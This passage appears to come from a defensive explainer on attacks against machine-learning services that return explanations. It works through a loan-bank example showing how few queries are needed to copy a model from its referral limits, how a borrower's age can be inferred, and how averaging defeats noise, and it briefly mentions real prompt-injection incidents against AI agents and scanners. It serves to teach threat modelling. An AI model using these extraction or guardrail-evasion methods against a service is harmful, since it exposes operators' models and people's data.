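| Recovering private keys from an output filter | Text in the filter's data | User | The model's replies, the words before the key | Laboratory simulation |
| Planting near-copies before deduplication | Presence in the training data | Contributor of data | Planted records and queries | Laboratory test |
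| Posting Anthropic's refusal string | An AI agent's availability | Wikipedia editors | A page that the agent reads | Incident |
| Opening malware with text about weapons | A scanner's verdict | Malware author | The file itself | Incident, effect tested later |

In a live test, researchers attack a commercial service, sometimes using a model they trained on it themselves. An incident is something people did outside research.

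The table leaves out success rates because they are not comparable. Oksuz and colleagues report that the explanation-guided membership attack by Liu and others found 2.2–3.7% of members on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran the same attack on the same dataset and found about 16% at the same false-positive rate. The models or the attacker's data may have differed. Figures for different kinds of attack are even harder to compare. For example, a copied model's 93% agreement with the original measures something almost entirely different from a membership test's area under the curve of 0.93.

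### Describing an attack

Oksuz and colleagues describe an attacker's situation with six elements:

T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩.

Here they are for two attacks on the bank:

| Element | A rival copies the model | A thief reads an applicant's letter |
|---|---|---|
| G: goal | The weights | Her age |
| K_M: knowledge of the model | It is a logistic regression | It is linear |
| O: prediction output | Probability | Not needed |
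| A_E: way of obtaining the explanation | The service returns a gradient | The service explains his own applications, and he steals her letter |
| K_D: side knowledge | None | None |
| Q: queries | One | Two |

Both attacks could be called "black-box", since neither attacker knows the weights. The bank could stop the rival by no longer returning gradients and probabilities, but that would not protect the applicant whose letter the thief has.

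There are five ways to obtain an explanation:

- *Returned on request.* The attacker sends an application and the service explains its decision.
- *Derived by the attacker.* The service returns no explanation, so the attacker makes one. If he raises the income on an application from 30,000 to 31,000 euros and the probability rises from 0.620 to 0.632, he knows that the gradient for income is about 0.12.
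- *Leaked from another person's report.* The attacker steals or intercepts an explanation, or finds it online because the applicant has posted it.
- *Privileged access.* An employee or auditor uses internal information. Cohen and Giryes, for example, identified training records by measuring each record's influence on the model's loss for that same record, which requires access to the model and its training.
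- *Released artefact.* The bank publishes a simple model that imitates the real one. Anyone can study a downloaded copy for as long as they like, and the bank cannot take it back.

Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, most of them on explanations of single decisions about images or tabular data. Few studies cover audio or the explanations that language models give. If no attacks on such a service have been reported, it may be safe, or researchers may not have looked for them yet.

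### Caller, data subject and adversary

Referring only to "the user" in an analysis can mix up the caller, the data subject and the adversary. A mortgage broker who submits 200 applications for clients is the caller, and each client is a data subject. A thief who breaks into the broker's email becomes the adversary without ever contacting the bank.

Each role calls for different protection. A strict query limit would lock out the honest broker without stopping the thief. The data subjects need the bank and the broker to store the letters safely and delete them when nobody needs them any more.

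The bank that operates the service can also be the adversary. Oksuz and colleagues exclude attacks that only manipulate explanations, so their scheme does not cover a bank that deceives its auditor. An analysis of the whole service should include the operator as a possible adversary, and someone other than the operator has to do that part of the analysis.

### Listing what the loan service reveals

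The bank can start by listing every output, including notices that nobody thinks of as outputs, and asking what each one depends on:

| Output | What the service uses to produce it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and probability | The model, the application | The weights |
| Referral to a loan officer | The model, the application, the limits of 0.68 and 0.72 | The weights |
| Shapley values | The model, the application, a sample of earlier borrowers | The weights, the applicant's answers, facts about the sample |
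| Counterfactual | The model, the application, sometimes a generator trained on borrowers' records | The decision boundary, traces of those records |
| Lockout notice | The model's query log | Whether somebody else has sent a similar application |

The sample of borrowers and the log are shared between customers, so one person's data can affect what another person sees. These shared components are easy to miss because they do not appear in the reply.

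Suppose the sample contains 50 borrowers with a mean age of 40. An attacker can work out this mean from the Shapley values for two applications of his own. The bank then adds one borrower, and the mean rises to 40.3. The new borrower's age is

51 × 40.3 − 50 × 40 = 55.3,

or about 55. The attacker needs Shapley values with about three decimals for this, and he has to know when the bank updated the sample. The bank could prevent the attack by rounding more, using a larger sample or updating it in big batches. Oksuz and colleagues also describe an explainer by Patel and others that protects such reference data with differential privacy.

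### Measuring and combining the outputs

Next, the bank should measure how much each output adds to the leakage by running the same attack with and without it. In one comparison, on recordings of brain activity, adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of a membership attack from 58% to 77%.

The result depends on the measure of success. Suppose the bank stops returning probabilities and only tells applicants whether it has approved, declined or referred them. A rival who knows the referral limits submits applications without debts and varies the income:

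| Reply changes | Income | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From declined to referred | 6,480 euros | 0.68 | 0.754 |
| From referred to approved | 10,290 euros | 0.72 | 0.944 |

With income in units of 10,000 euros, its weight is

(0.944 − 0.754) / (1.029 − 0.648) = 0.50.

The constant follows from either row, and a similar search over debts gives the weight of −1.20. Each of the three searches takes about 11 applications if the rival starts with a range of 20,000 euros and narrows it to ten, so he needs about 33 in total. A guardrail that locks out clients after hundreds of similar applications would not lock him out.

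The referral notice doesn't help the rival's copy get more automatic decisions right, because he could already find the line between approved and declined applicants. But it does let him recover all the information about the probabilities that the bank tried to withhold. The bank should therefore measure either how many decisions the copy gets right or how accurately the rival recovers the probabilities, depending on what it wants to protect.

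This leak comes from combining a notice with two published limits, so testing each output alone can miss it. Oksuz and colleagues recommend judging a service by the strongest attack on all its outputs together.

Testing the outputs together also reveals ordinary mistakes. The bank told an applicant with an income of 30,000 euros that it would approve her if her debts were 9,000 euros. Her probability would then be 0.70, which is enough under the original rule but falls between the referral limits. After paying off 3,000 euros, she would be referred to a loan officer instead of approved. If the bank refers such cases, its explainer should give a target of about 8,200 euros in debts.

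### Testing an attacker who knows the defence

A bank should assume that attackers know how its defences work. Debenedetti and colleagues make the same assumption in their tests, for three reasons. Privacy that depends only on secret settings will probably not last, many developers use the same standard tools, and some attacks, including the one on GitHub Copilot, work without exact knowledge of the system.

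Suppose the bank adds random noise to each Shapley value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a thief with one letter, this makes the applicant's age uncertain by about five years, since age has a weight of 0.02 per year. But a rival who wants the weights can request explanations of his own application 100 times and average them, which reduces the noise to

0.1 / √100 = 0.01.

The bank could return the same noisy explanation whenever someone repeats an application. The rival would then change the income by one euro each time. A test that used only one request per application would have made this defence look much more effective than it is.

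### Checking what happens when a part fails

The bank should also plan for the failure of each part. Suppose it refers 50 applications a day to its loan officers, who can handle 80. An attacker who has found the referral limits submits another 100 a day with probabilities of about 0.70, so that these are referred too. The attacker's applications need not look alike, since one might have an income of 8,000 euros and no debts, and another an income of 20,000 euros and debts of 4,900. After five days, 350 applications are waiting.

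Automatically declining the applications in the queue would turn away honest people, while automatically approving them would make it easier for the attacker's accomplices to get loans. The bank would do better to check applicants' identities before referring their applications, and to decide in advance which cases officers should handle first.

The same questions apply to the other parts. If the explainer fails, does the bank send a decision without a reason, or wait? If the guardrail blocks a request, does anyone tell the applicant? The bank also needs a way to notice these failures from outside the model, for example by counting referrals and blocked requests each day.

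### Matching defences to attacks

A defence usually protects one thing against one way of obtaining it:

| How the attacker gets the explanation | Useful defences | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Returned on request | Less detail, altered explanations, query limits | Explanations that attackers derive themselves |
| Derived by the attacker | Less detailed predictions, limits on probing | Letters that have already leaked |
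| Leaked from another person's report | Encryption, access controls, deletion | Applicants who share their own letters |
| Privileged access | Restricted access to training data and internal tools | Misuse by people who need that access |
| Released artefact | Privacy tests before release | Better attacks that appear afterwards |

A defence can protect one output and leave another open. MemGuard, for example, adds noise only to the confidence scores. Liu and others tested it against their explanation-guided attack, which still reached an area under the curve of 0.872–0.885 with four kinds of explanation. Oksuz and colleagues attribute this to the unprotected explanations. The attack's repeated queries may also have helped, since a version without explanations did much better than older attacks too. Either way, a bank that used MemGuard would be wrong to call its service safe from membership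 inference.

If a developer protects only the explanations, an attacker can still use the confidence scores. Oksuz and colleagues therefore object to calling a defence "privacy-preserving" without further detail. A developer should state what the defence protects and how an attacker could still get at it.

### What official guidance covers

The US taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues begins with an index that sorts attacks by the attacker's aim. Most of the cases above fit into this index. Model extraction and membership inference have their own entries, and a refusal string hidden in a document is a form of indirect prompt injection, which is listed under availability and other aims. But the index has no separate entries for explanations, confidence scores or guardrails, or for an operator who deceives an auditor, so a developer who uses it as a checklist has to work out which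 parts of the system each attack could exploit.

The taxonomy is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept. According to Vassilev and colleagues' publication page, NIST has found an error on the page where the index begins and may correct it in a later edition.

*Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), deals more directly with outputs. It asks developers to consider whether users need a confidence score with several decimals or just a simple classification. It also suggests giving engineers and administrators more detail than ordinary users, and showing results on a dashboard while restricting access by programs. For the loan service, this would mean reserving exact probabilities for internal audits. The advice is sensible, but a simple classification can still reveal the probabilities, as the referral example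 showed. NCSC acknowledges that some attacks need only the basic output, though it says these are technically harder.

Research on auxiliary mechanisms complicates three of its other recommendations:

- *Simple models.* NCSC advises developers to start with simple, interpretable models, which may be open to fewer kinds of attack. They tend to memorise less about individuals, but they are also the easiest to copy exactly.
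- *Query logs.* It recommends logging what users send and looking for unusual patterns. If the service visibly rejects a query because of what other users have sent, the log leaks their queries. Sending the alert only to the bank's own staff would avoid this.
- *Unfamiliar inputs.* It suggests detecting them from the model's confidence, and says that such a detector might also catch some attacks. But attackers can manipulate confidence too, so the bank should test the detector against people who try to fool it.

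NCSC also asks what would happen to the rest of the system if the machine learning component failed, and warns that developers cannot rely on the model to detect a rise in its own error rate. It is also useful to ask what would happen to the rest of the system if an explainer or guardrail failed.

NCSC refers developers to MITRE ATLAS for information on specific attacks. ATLAS is a public collection of techniques and case studies drawn from real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic research, so criminals have not necessarily used every technique it lists. NCSC also links to material on general secure software development from OWASP, a non-profit organisation. Secure development is necessary, but an explainer can reveal a model's weights even if its code has no bugs.

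### Do real attackers use these methods?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on attacks has drifted away from practice, where real attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tricks. Its evidence includes 100 "evasive" phishing pages and entries to a 2021 competition on evading phishing detectors.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders normally cannot see such a model's gradients or send it test queries, and they cannot change one traffic feature without affecting others. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It argues that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks are therefore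 not worthwhile in this field.

The incidents in the table support the claim about methods, because none of them required computing a gradient. Wikipedia editors pasted a string that Anthropic had published, and a malware author wrote text about weapons. Anthropic alleges that laboratories copied Claude by collecting ordinary replies through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

But the incidents do not justify ignoring auxiliary mechanisms. In the first two, people exploited the guardrail itself, and it made their attack easier. Many of the laboratory attacks are also simple. Copying the bank's model takes a few applications and some school algebra, and a thief can work out an applicant's age from her letter with a pocket calculator.

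The objection also concerns outside attackers, whereas a dishonest lender has its own model's weights and can compute as many gradients as it likes. It can hire people to build a deceptive model, and it has time to test the result before an auditor arrives.

Recorded incidents are also an incomplete guide to what attackers do. Someone whose request is blocked may report it, but a rival who copies a model with 33 applications looks like a customer who keeps changing the details. Nobody would notice a thief working out someone's age at home. Privacy attacks could therefore be common and still rarely appear in the record, though this is not evidence that they are common.

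In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also see a gap between research and practice. They note, for example, that researchers often study models in isolation, although models in practice are part of a larger pipeline. This is a reason to study explainers and filters more, with realistic assumptions about access.

A bank with a limited budget should first test attacks that need only an application form, a stolen letter or a sentence in a document. Attacks that need the model's weights can wait if the bank keeps the weights secret and worries only about outsiders. The bank's auditor should start with the bank, comparing its decisions about similar applicants before reading its explanations.
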